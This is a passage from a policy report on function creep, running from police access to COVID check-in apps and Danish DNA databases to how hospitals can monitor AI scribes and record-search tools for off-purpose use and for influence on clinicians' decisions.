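By late May, police had sought SafeWA data seven times. One request concerned an assault that left someone with a cut lip. The department handed over data three times, covering more than 2,400 people. Its head had warned the police commissioner, Christopher Dawson, in March that police use could undermine public confidence in the app. As the state's emergency coordinator, Dawson had also issued the order that made registration compulsory. He made "no apologies" for his officers' lawful requests, the Batemans Bay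 Post reported.

The Health Department disclosed the police orders in March 2021, when the state's auditor general asked how people were using the data during a routine audit of government software. The public learned of the orders only in June. In between, the premier asked police to stop and they refused, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. The government then introduced a bill on June 15, and it became law on June 21.

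Western Australia's *Protection of Information* (2021) Act is stricter than Singapore's law because it has no exception for murder. It allows check-in data to be used only for contact tracing and a few connected purposes, such as prosecuting people who gave false details, and it overrides the police's other powers. Anyone who uses the data for something else can go to prison for three years. But the Act let police keep using data they had already obtained under an order, so they could keep the racetrack check-ins for Martin's case.

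The state had a good model from the start. Australia's federal app, COVIDSafe, launched in April 2020 with a ban on police use of its data that overrode all other laws, and parliament turned the ban into an act within weeks. The privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf warned in December 2020 that state check-in data would be a "honey pot" for investigators, the same month that police first obtained it. The Australian Capital Territory proposed a similar ban in August 2021, before anyone had tried to use its app's data this way (ACT Parliamentary Counsel, 2021).

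### A German ban that officials got around

Police in Mainz obtained check-in data from the Luca app in late 2021, although German law already allowed only health authorities to use the data and banned its use in criminal prosecutions, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) and Liberties, a civil rights group. Luca encrypted each guest's details twice, once with a key from the health authority, and stored them on central servers.

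Police wanted witnesses after a man fell while leaving a restaurant and later died. The local health department reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant, which released the guests' details, and at least 21 of them helped police, according to The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022).

9to5Mac (2022) suggests instead that police got someone at the restaurant to report a false positive test. On either account, the ban and the encryption failed to protect the names because the names were stored on a server and a claim of infection was enough to unlock them.

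Bavaria dropped Luca two weeks after the scandal became public and switched to the federal Corona-Warn-App, which uses Apple and Google's system. The Bavarian government's *Bayern setzt künftig auf anonymisierte Corona-Kontaktverfolgung* (2022) gives the Omicron variant as the reason, so the scandal may have had little influence on the decision.

### Apple and Google's exposure notifications

Apple and Google announced their system in April 2020, and only public health authorities could use it. Each phone with the system switched on broadcasts a string of random numbers by Bluetooth, changes the string every 10 to 20 minutes, and stores the strings it receives from nearby phones.

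A few days later one of the passengers tests positive and agrees to report it. That person's phone uploads the keys to its broadcasts from the last 14 days, as Google's *Overview of COVID 19 Exposure Notification* explains. At least once a day, every participating phone downloads the list of uploaded keys and compares it with the strings it has stored. The other passenger's phone finds a match and shows a warning. The health authority's server never receives a list of who sat near whom.

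If police had asked for this server's data after the murder at the racetrack, they would have received random keys from infected people who had agreed to share them, with no names or places. A seized phone would contain other people's strings, also without names. Police with two phones might in principle be able to show that the phones had been close together, but they would already need to know whose phones to seize.

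When Google and Apple's Exposure Notifications system warns a user, it shares the day of the contact, its length, the signal strength and the type of diagnosis with the health authority's app, according to the companies' *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). These details do not identify the infected person.

A more serious problem emerged in April 2021, when AppCensus' *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data* reported that Google's Android version wrote the random strings to a system log that hundreds of other apps could read. *CVE-2021-31815 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists what an attacker could learn from the log, including a user's location history, social contacts and sometimes infection status. AppCensus considers this a mistake in Google's software, not a flaw in the design. Google's privacy assurances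 were still wrong for some time, as The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private—But It Wasn’t* (2021) pointed out.

The design also protects only the data that passes through it. Germany had two apps at the same time, the Corona-Warn-App, which did not collect names, and Luca, which did, and police in Mainz used Luca.

This protection also prevents health officials from seeing a user's contacts, so they cannot call them or order them to quarantine. Singapore's officials could see contacts, and the government said that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half. A health authority that chose Apple and Google's design gave up some of that speed.

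### Denmark's DNA database

The pandemic apps changed purpose within months, but forensic DNA databases have done so over years. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) traces how this happened in Denmark. In 2000, parliament approved a database in which police could register only people charged with one of a short list of serious crimes, such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had not come up in six years of political debate.

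That autumn, police on the island of Bornholm faced a wave of burglaries and noticed a gap in the law. They could not register a burglar, but they could store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could extract a profile from saliva on the cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles that burglars often left behind. When police charged someone with burglary, they took a blood sample and compared it with the stored traces, without adding the person to the database.

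In early 2001 one suspect matched four traces and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and police in Copenhagen adapted it to link cannabis dealers to abandoned stalls. By 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries far outnumbered all other profiles in the database. Parliament changed the law in 2005 to let police register burglars, drug dealers and most other people charged with imprisonable offenses. By 2017 the database held more than 110,000 people's profiles.

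Each step only modestly extended the one before, but together they turned a tool for investigating murder and rape into a routine part of police work. In the first steps, the police used the tool outside its intended purpose, and parliament then authorized a practice that had been normal for years.

Johanne Dahl and Ann Sætnan reached a similar conclusion about forensic DNA databases in a 2009 study whose title begins "It all happened so slowly". As Bøge and Lauritsen summarize it, they argue that users are creative, that the technology can serve many purposes, and that people's moral views shift once a system is in place. This shift in moral views is the hardest to guard against. A proposal to register burglars' DNA might have met strong opposition in 1999, but by 2005 the database had already caught many of them.

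Bøge and Lauritsen add that such growth is not automatic. On Bornholm it needed a laboratory technique, careless burglars and a legal gap. European governments found it much harder to connect their national databases. The network was supposed to be ready in August 2011, but incompatible software and differences between national DNA profiles delayed it, and Denmark was still not fully connected in 2017.

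### First exceptions and later ones

The first exception to a limit is often the hardest to oppose. In Western Australia, the first exception was for a gang murder, and within six months police were asking for data in a case involving a cut lip. In Singapore, members of parliament wanted to add molestation and offenses against vulnerable people to the list of seven categories during the debate itself. Tan agreed that the data would help solve those crimes but refused because they were less serious than the seven categories. Writing the list into law made that refusal easier to enforce, since officials who released data for any other offense would be committing a crime.

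In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the Swedish legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi shows how an exception can become a precedent. In the 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organizations whom it could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. Official inquiries in the late 1980s refused to extend this to anyone else. But in 2007, after the September 11, Madrid and London attacks, the government gave the security service much wider powers and cited the old law as evidence that these powers were not new.

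Naarttijärvi also describes "safeguard rollbacks", in which a system keeps its purpose but loses its protections. In 2013 Sweden let police direct some of the military's interception of internet traffic, on condition that they received no intelligence about open criminal investigations. The government dropped that condition in 2019 because the military would have had to stop reporting on a planned terrorist attack as soon as police opened an investigation into it.

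Several of these extensions may have been justified. Sharing DNA profiles across borders linked a Danish man to a murder in Norway, and few people would want police to ignore such a match. Legislators in Singapore, Denmark and Sweden debated the changes, and voters could object. But Singapore's parliament passed its law in a single sitting, and Denmark's parliament voted on a method most police districts were already using.

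In Singapore and Western Australia, the discovery of police access led to new laws within weeks, probably because millions of users could see that a promise to them had been broken. Danish police, however, publicized their burglary case themselves as a success, and more districts adopted the method.

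## How drift could be detected

Western Australia's Health Department disclosed the police orders for its check-in data when the state's auditor general asked how people were using the data. Someone also needs to check whether a hospital's paperwork tools have drifted, and where to look depends on the kind of drift.

### Added functions

A hospital can notice that an AI scribe has gained a function only if it recorded what the scribe did at the start. A record that describes the scribe only as a "documentation tool" would still be accurate after the scribe began to suggest diagnoses. A useful record lists each output (transcripts, summaries, billing codes, draft orders), the data the software reads, the people who see the results, and the evidence behind the approval. The hospital then compares every release note with this list.

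The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership organization that writes guidance for hospitals and clinics, recommends a simpler version. Its *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) tells small clinics to keep an inventory of their suppliers' AI tools and review each supplier once a year. This is affordable but slow. Abridge released decision support at the end of March 2026 and extended it to whole health systems in August, so a clinic that held its review every February would not have learned of either change until February 2027.

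No committee could fully review every update, so a hospital needs a rule for which ones need review. A new kind of output is a sensible trigger. For example, a panel that shows the doctor information nobody mentioned in the consultation needs a new review, but a tidier layout for notes does not. A change in the data the software reads should also trigger a review.

Some important changes to a tool would not appear in a list of its functions. Duke's health system built a tool called Scout, which searches a patient's record, answers questions about it and cites the source of each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the shortcut for searching a patient's entire history with one for a two-year window. Duke did this because of cost, as a full-history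 task typically cost $1.51 and a 30-day task 13 cents. Clinicians can still enter earlier dates by hand, but nearly a third of tasks in May had used the full-history shortcut. Scout's functions stayed the same, but a summary for the tired woman might now leave out a bleeding ulcer from five years ago.

A hospital can detect drift by repeating the same requests on the same test patients after each update. Stanford Medicine does this for the fixed tasks in ChatEHR, its own tool for asking questions about patients' records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff rerun each task's test set whenever the underlying language model changes. They also periodically re-extract some test patients' data to check whether the record system now supplies something different.

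Clinicians can also add functions to Scout by saving a prompt as a "SmartTask" and reusing it on other patients. By August 2026 they had used 752 SmartTasks a total of 15,322 times, and only two had been through approval for the whole health system. Duke asks for more evidence as more people use a SmartTask. One person can use it without any evidence, a group of up to five needs a success rate above 85% on at least five patient cases, and a group of up to 20 needs at least 30 test runs and a central review.

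Five cases is a weak test. If each case either passes or fails, only a perfect score beats 85%, and a SmartTask that fails 30% of the time would still pass all five about one time in six. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had independently validated the thresholds. The rule also depends on how many people use a SmartTask and ignores what it produces, so one doctor could save a prompt that recommends drug doses without any outside check. Yeh and colleagues reply that restricting who may write prompts drove staff to keep them in personal documents, where nobody could oversee them. Duke does log every use, so it can identify the affected users when a fault is found.

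### Off-purpose use

Query logs are the best evidence of use outside a tool's stated purpose, but few hospitals have published any. At Duke, 2,635 users gave Scout 80,465 tasks over 11 months. Yeh and colleagues say that Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. They used a language model to sort the tasks by type of request, and in 14.7% the user asked Scout to "evaluate or derive" something. That category covers calculations, disease stages, eligibility checks, risk assessments and recommendations. One user asked Scout to work out how urgently a patient needed care from the vital signs, triage note and medical history. The category made up 43% of tasks from the 148 registered nurses, who had joined through the trial or other early access.

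The 14.7% figure is not the share of Scout's use that was off-purpose. Checking whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial is neither diagnosis nor treatment, and Duke's oversight committee for clinical decision support had approved the tool. But the figure could also undercount clinical requests. When a prompt asked for several things, the classifier gave priority to drafting, so it would probably have labeled a request to write an intensive care "assessment and plan" as drafting, although the plan is a treatment decision. The classifier also read only the prompts, so its labels do not show how often Scout gave a recommendation when asked for one.

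Off-purpose use is easier to recognize in a general office chatbot. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* (Black, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,503 conversations at Stanford's children's hospital. Of these, 98% came from staff who do not diagnose or prescribe, a group that included nurses. Most conversations were about emails and documents, but 5.9% were medical questions. Some asked for general information, such as the symptoms of a common virus. Another listed a patient's three seizure drugs, constipation and abdominal pain, and asked for the possible diagnoses.

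Black and colleagues could not tell who asked the questions because the hospital had recorded job roles inconsistently. They suggest that the few clinicians on the system, or staff who deal with insurers, may account for many of them. They recommend dashboards that show use by department and raise an alert when use changes suddenly, such as a jump in clinical questions from a non-clinical department. Such an alert would miss slow growth, which is the kind Koops's definition of function creep concerns. Comparing each month with the first month after approval, as well as with the previous month, would catch slow growth with little extra work.

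#### What a clean sample proves

Reading every query would take too long, so a hospital has to sample. For example, a nurse might read 300 randomly chosen queries from an AI scribe's chat box, which is meant for rewording letters, and find none that asks for a diagnosis.

If 1% of all queries did ask for one, each sampled query would have a 99% chance of being harmless, and the chance that all 300 were harmless would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A larger share would make a clean sample even less likely, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 1%.

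If a random sample of *n* contains no cases, the upper limit on the true share is about 3 divided by *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A sample of 100 with no cases therefore gives a limit of 3%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes a sample of 3,000.

In a hospital whose staff send 20,000 queries a month, a limit of 1% still allows up to 200 requests for a diagnosis. A sample of queries also overrepresents heavy users. The busiest fifth of Scout's users produced 59% of its tasks, so a sample of 300 would contain about 177 from them and very few from occasional users. A hospital that wants to know how many of its staff ask for diagnoses should first sample users, then read some queries from each.

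The calculation assumes that the reader recognizes every diagnostic query. If the reader catches only 70% of them, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%. Software used as the reader misses some diagnostic queries and wrongly flags others that are not diagnostic. When two clinicians checked the medical labels that a model had given to 100 ChatEHR queries, they agreed with the labels 73.5% of the time on average.

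False alarms matter most when the thing a hospital is looking for is rare. Suppose 2% of queries really ask for a diagnosis, and the software catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 6.7% of all queries, and nearly three-quarters of the flags will be wrong. A hospital that knows both error rates can correct for them:

True share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%

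People have to label several hundred queries by hand to estimate the classifier's error rates. Yeh and colleagues had a physician review samples of the labels but did not estimate the classifier's accuracy, so nobody can use its error rates to correct the 14.7% figure.

#### Test prompts

Test prompts can show how the tool would respond to requests that staff have not yet made and that logs therefore do not contain. A tester can type "what is the likely cause?" into the scribe's chat box, then try less direct requests, such as asking it to add the most likely cause to a letter. One refusal proves little, because a language model may answer the same request differently the next time. If the tool refuses all of 60 varied requests, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate on similar requests is no more than about 5%. The tests need repeating after every update, since a supplier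 has little reason to announce that its product now refuses less often.

Duke's security reviewers tried to make Scout reveal other patients' data or produce overtly harmful content. They could not extract other patients' data. But a security review is unlikely to cover a doctor asking a search tool which antibiotic to use, because the doctor isn't attacking the tool.

### Decision influence

The easiest way to look for signs that the software is influencing clinicians' decisions is to measure how much they edit its drafts and how quickly they sign them. The EHR usually records enough to calculate both. A 400-word note takes well over a minute to read, so a doctor who signs one ten seconds after opening it cannot have read it all.

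Edit rates are harder to interpret, because good drafts and unread drafts both go unedited. Averages can also hide the cases that matter. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya, where software commented on the notes clinicians had written. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, which suggests they seldom deferred to it. Yet 67 of the software's 115 actively harmful recommendations ended up in the final record. The software also helped, since in 118 visits clinicians fully removed a risk that had been in their first notes.

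A hospital can test directly whether clinicians read what they sign by planting errors in AI drafts. Doctors in one simulation missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages, but a hospital needs to know how its own staff do on an ordinary day. It can plant the errors in the charts of fictional patients, which is safe, but staff can easily recognize these charts. It can also plant them in real drafts and have the software stop the note at signing and reveal the error. This is more realistic, but if the software fails to stop the note, a false statement enters a patient's record. Staff should know in advance that planted errors will appear, even if the warning makes them read more carefully for a while.

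Such a test measures a department's miss rate much more precisely than a single doctor's. If a department misses 10 of 50 planted errors, its true miss rate is probably between 10% and 34%. If one doctor misses one of five, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 70%, so a ranking of doctors based on these results would mostly reflect chance.

None of these checks follows a note after the doctor signs it. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that safety must be measured at that later stage, because people copy, summarize and code signed notes, and other AI tools read them. A hospital could sample errors found in signed notes and look for each one in the patient's later notes, diagnosis codes and summaries. That would show how far those errors spread, but not how far undetected errors do.

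#### How many visits a comparison needs

Comparing the treatment of similar patients with and without the tool gives the most direct evidence, but it takes a great many patients. In the Massachusetts study, doctors recorded a depression diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or made a referral in 16.8% of visits without a scribe and 13.9% with an AI scribe. A hospital that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size could use the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

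Visits per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With the study's figures, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.260 ÷ 0.00084, or about 2,430 visits in each group.

The raw difference may exaggerate the scribe's effect, since Castro and colleagues reported an adjusted odds ratio of 0.83, which implies a smaller fall. Prescribing is a better measure of treatment than diagnosis codes, but new antidepressant prescriptions were written at only 66 visits without a scribe and 52 with one.

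| Outcome | Without a scribe | With an AI scribe | Visits needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, raw rates | 16.8% | 13.9% | 2,430 |
| Any of the three, adjusted | 16.8% | 14.4% | 3,440 |
| New antidepressant prescription | 1.3% | 1.0% | 23,700 |

All three figures are too low in practice because they were calculated as if every visit were independent. Visits to the same doctor resemble each other, since some doctors diagnose depression more readily than others. If each doctor contributed 50 visits and differences between doctors accounted for just 2% of the variation, the hospital would need about twice as many visits.

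A practice with four doctors who each do 400 annual check-ups a year would need three years to collect two groups of 2,430, and with so few doctors it still could not separate the scribe's effect from the doctors' habits. A large health system could make the first two comparisons within a year. The comparison of new prescriptions, which is the closest to a real change in treatment, would probably need several systems to pool their data.

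#### Separating the scribe from the doctors who chose it

Even in a large sample, other differences between the groups could explain the result. Difference-in-differences removes some of this confounding by comparing changes in each group's referrals, so the estimate isn't biased just because adopters always referred fewer patients.

Because the method compares four averages, each with its own chance error, it needs roughly four times as many visits in total as a simple comparison, or about 19,400 instead of 4,860 for the raw rates above. It also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If the adopters' clinics started a depression screening program in the same month they adopted the scribe, the estimate of the scribe's effect would include the program's effect too.

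Random assignment avoids that assumption, and *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* showed that it is feasible. Castro and colleagues worry that too little time is left for more trials, but a gradual rollout could serve as one. In the Massachusetts health systems they describe, some doctors had scribes while others were still waiting. If the systems had chosen at random who went first, the rollout would have been a trial at almost no extra cost.

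Random withholding can work even after every doctor has a scribe. A hospital might switch it off for a randomly chosen 5% of visits, a modest imposition on doctors. To detect the raw difference in the psychiatric study, it would need about 1,370 visits without the scribe and about 26,000 with it, again before allowing for differences between doctors. However, a doctor who has come to rely on a scribe may take worse notes without it than before they had one. Withholding the tool for several weeks at a time would reduce this problem but annoy doctors more.

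A hospital that frequently checks its figures also needs a rule for how many times it may do so. If it tests for a change every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes current monitoring of clinical AI as often manual, sporadic and reactive. It proposes separate hypothesis tests for a change in the incoming data and a fall in the tool's performance, and favors methods that need few hand-checked cases.

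### What exists in late 2026

Medical device law imposes the strongest duty to monitor, but in the UK that duty no longer applies to makers of ordinary AI scribes that produce summaries. The MHRA tells users of non-device products to consider carefully how to deploy them safely and, in England, refers them to NHS guidance.

Even for devices, monitoring is limited. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The FDA has asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in practice. In that request, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *Request for Comments*, the agency concedes that static tests "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments."

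Administrative tools fall outside that work because they are not devices. The FDA is also looking for a different problem, which Healthcare Dive reports is "data drift", in which a device performs worse in practice than in the tests behind its authorization. An AI scribe would show no data drift if its summaries stayed just as accurate while doctors gradually stopped reading them.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published AI guidance with CHAI in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary safety reporting among its seven elements. In June 2026, the commission launched a certification for hospitals that can show they have governance, safeguards, staff training and monitoring. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission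 Launches Certification* quotes a hospital executive who had long wanted such a framework because AI is now used in both clinical and administrative work.

The Joint Commission's AI governance certification can cover administrative tools, but it is voluntary. Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) notes that it does not evaluate individual products or appropriate use cases. A hospital with a sound process for monitoring its sepsis alarm could earn the certificate without monitoring its AI scribe.

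CHAI's own risk tool could lead a hospital to do that. For distance from the patient, it scores an AI tool as low risk if the tool supports "back office, administrative tasks", medium if it handles scheduling, and high if a professional uses it as part of a clinical judgment. It also gives a low risk score when a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it. A hospital that regards its scribe as administrative, and assumes that doctors read every note, would give it the lowest score on both measures. Monitoring ought to test both of those beliefs. The risk tool has other measures, including how hard the output is to monitor and how far errors can spread, and a careful committee could use them to raise the score.

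#### Hospital programs

Few hospitals have published results. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a review of 35 governance frameworks and reports that such work lacks data on how governance operates in practice. It adds that an earlier playbook for monitoring scribes, tried with 20 providers over 8,527 visits, measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

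Stanford's program is among the most thorough. For ChatEHR's chat window, staff analyzed a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025, including 719 summaries of patients' records. The summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. These figures come from checking each statement in a summary against the record, which cannot reveal what the summary left out. Users' complaints would not have revealed these omissions either, because only about 5% of users gave any feedback.

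For some automated tasks, Stanford also tracks what clinicians do next, which is the closest any of these programs comes to measuring how much the software influences decisions. One task looks for inpatients who might suit hospice care. When clinicians agreed with its suggestion, they referred the patient 20% of the time. But without the referral rate for similar patients before the software was introduced, nobody can tell how many of those referrals it caused.

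In another Stanford task, AI screens patients for transfer to a unit for less severe illness. The task resembles bed management, and it spares staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day. Shah and colleagues estimate that it brings in more than $2 million a year, but they give no figure for its accuracy in use, because it started before the hospital was consistently collecting clinicians' feedback. A wrong suggestion could still move a patient to a unit that provides too little care.

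In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task at Duke found an error that usage logs would not have revealed. The model occasionally misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. The task was not yet in clinical use, and Duke later instructed Scout as a whole to copy medication details word for word. The same paper does not establish Scout's effect on safety or quality, so Duke knows a good deal about what staff ask but not whether the answers change their decisions.

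### Who holds the logs, and who has reason to look

Duke and Stanford can study their logs because they built the tools. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* describes a router that Stanford's computer scientists built between the hospital's software and the language models. It records every request, whichever company made the model. A scribe that runs on its supplier's own servers would normally bypass the router.

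When a hospital buys an AI scribe, the supplier usually has the fullest logs. The supplier has commercial reasons to count users and fix errors, but less reason to check whether doctors are using the scribe for diagnosis, because finding that they are might oblige it to redesign the product or treat it as a medical device. The hospital can get the logs only if its contract says so. CHAI advises clinics to seek a right to audit, but acknowledges that community health centers have little power to negotiate.

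Hospitals have mixed motives too. They are responsible for patients' safety, but some now value scribes for the extra revenue, and an audit that found misleading diagnoses could cost them money. Insurers have strong reason to look for inflated bills but much less to look for missed depression. Illinois relies mostly on complaints, and patients rarely know enough to complain. Outside researchers have the best reason to compare patients' treatment, but they need a hospital's permission to see the data.

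Clinicians may reasonably fear that logged edit rates and signing times could be used against them in performance reviews or malpractice suits. Investigators already use prescription databases to find doctors who appear to overprescribe. Once doctors suspected such use of the logs, some would change a word in each note and leave it open for two minutes, and the figures would no longer show whether doctors had read the notes.

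Scout's users agree that Duke may log their use for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. The list is clear, but an agreement with an employer is closer to Singapore's original promise than to the law that replaced it. A firmer limit would keep names out of the data from the start. Reviewers could receive queries without names, and managers could see totals for departments above a minimum size. An independent team would hold the key linking queries to names, for use when a patient was at risk. A court might still order the hospital to hand over the key, so keeping the data only briefly would also help, though it would limit later research.

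The other common objection is that monitoring costs too much. One speaker, in slides published by the National Academies, describes monitoring after deployment as "dashboards no one has staff to act on". That is a fair criticism of elaborate systems, but the simplest checks take little staff time. Reading 300 short queries at a minute each takes five hours, and comparing release notes with a one-page list takes less. Even a small practice could do both every few months. Only a large health system, a national health service or a group of insurers has enough patients to compare treatment, so a small practice would have to rely on one of them to publish its findings.
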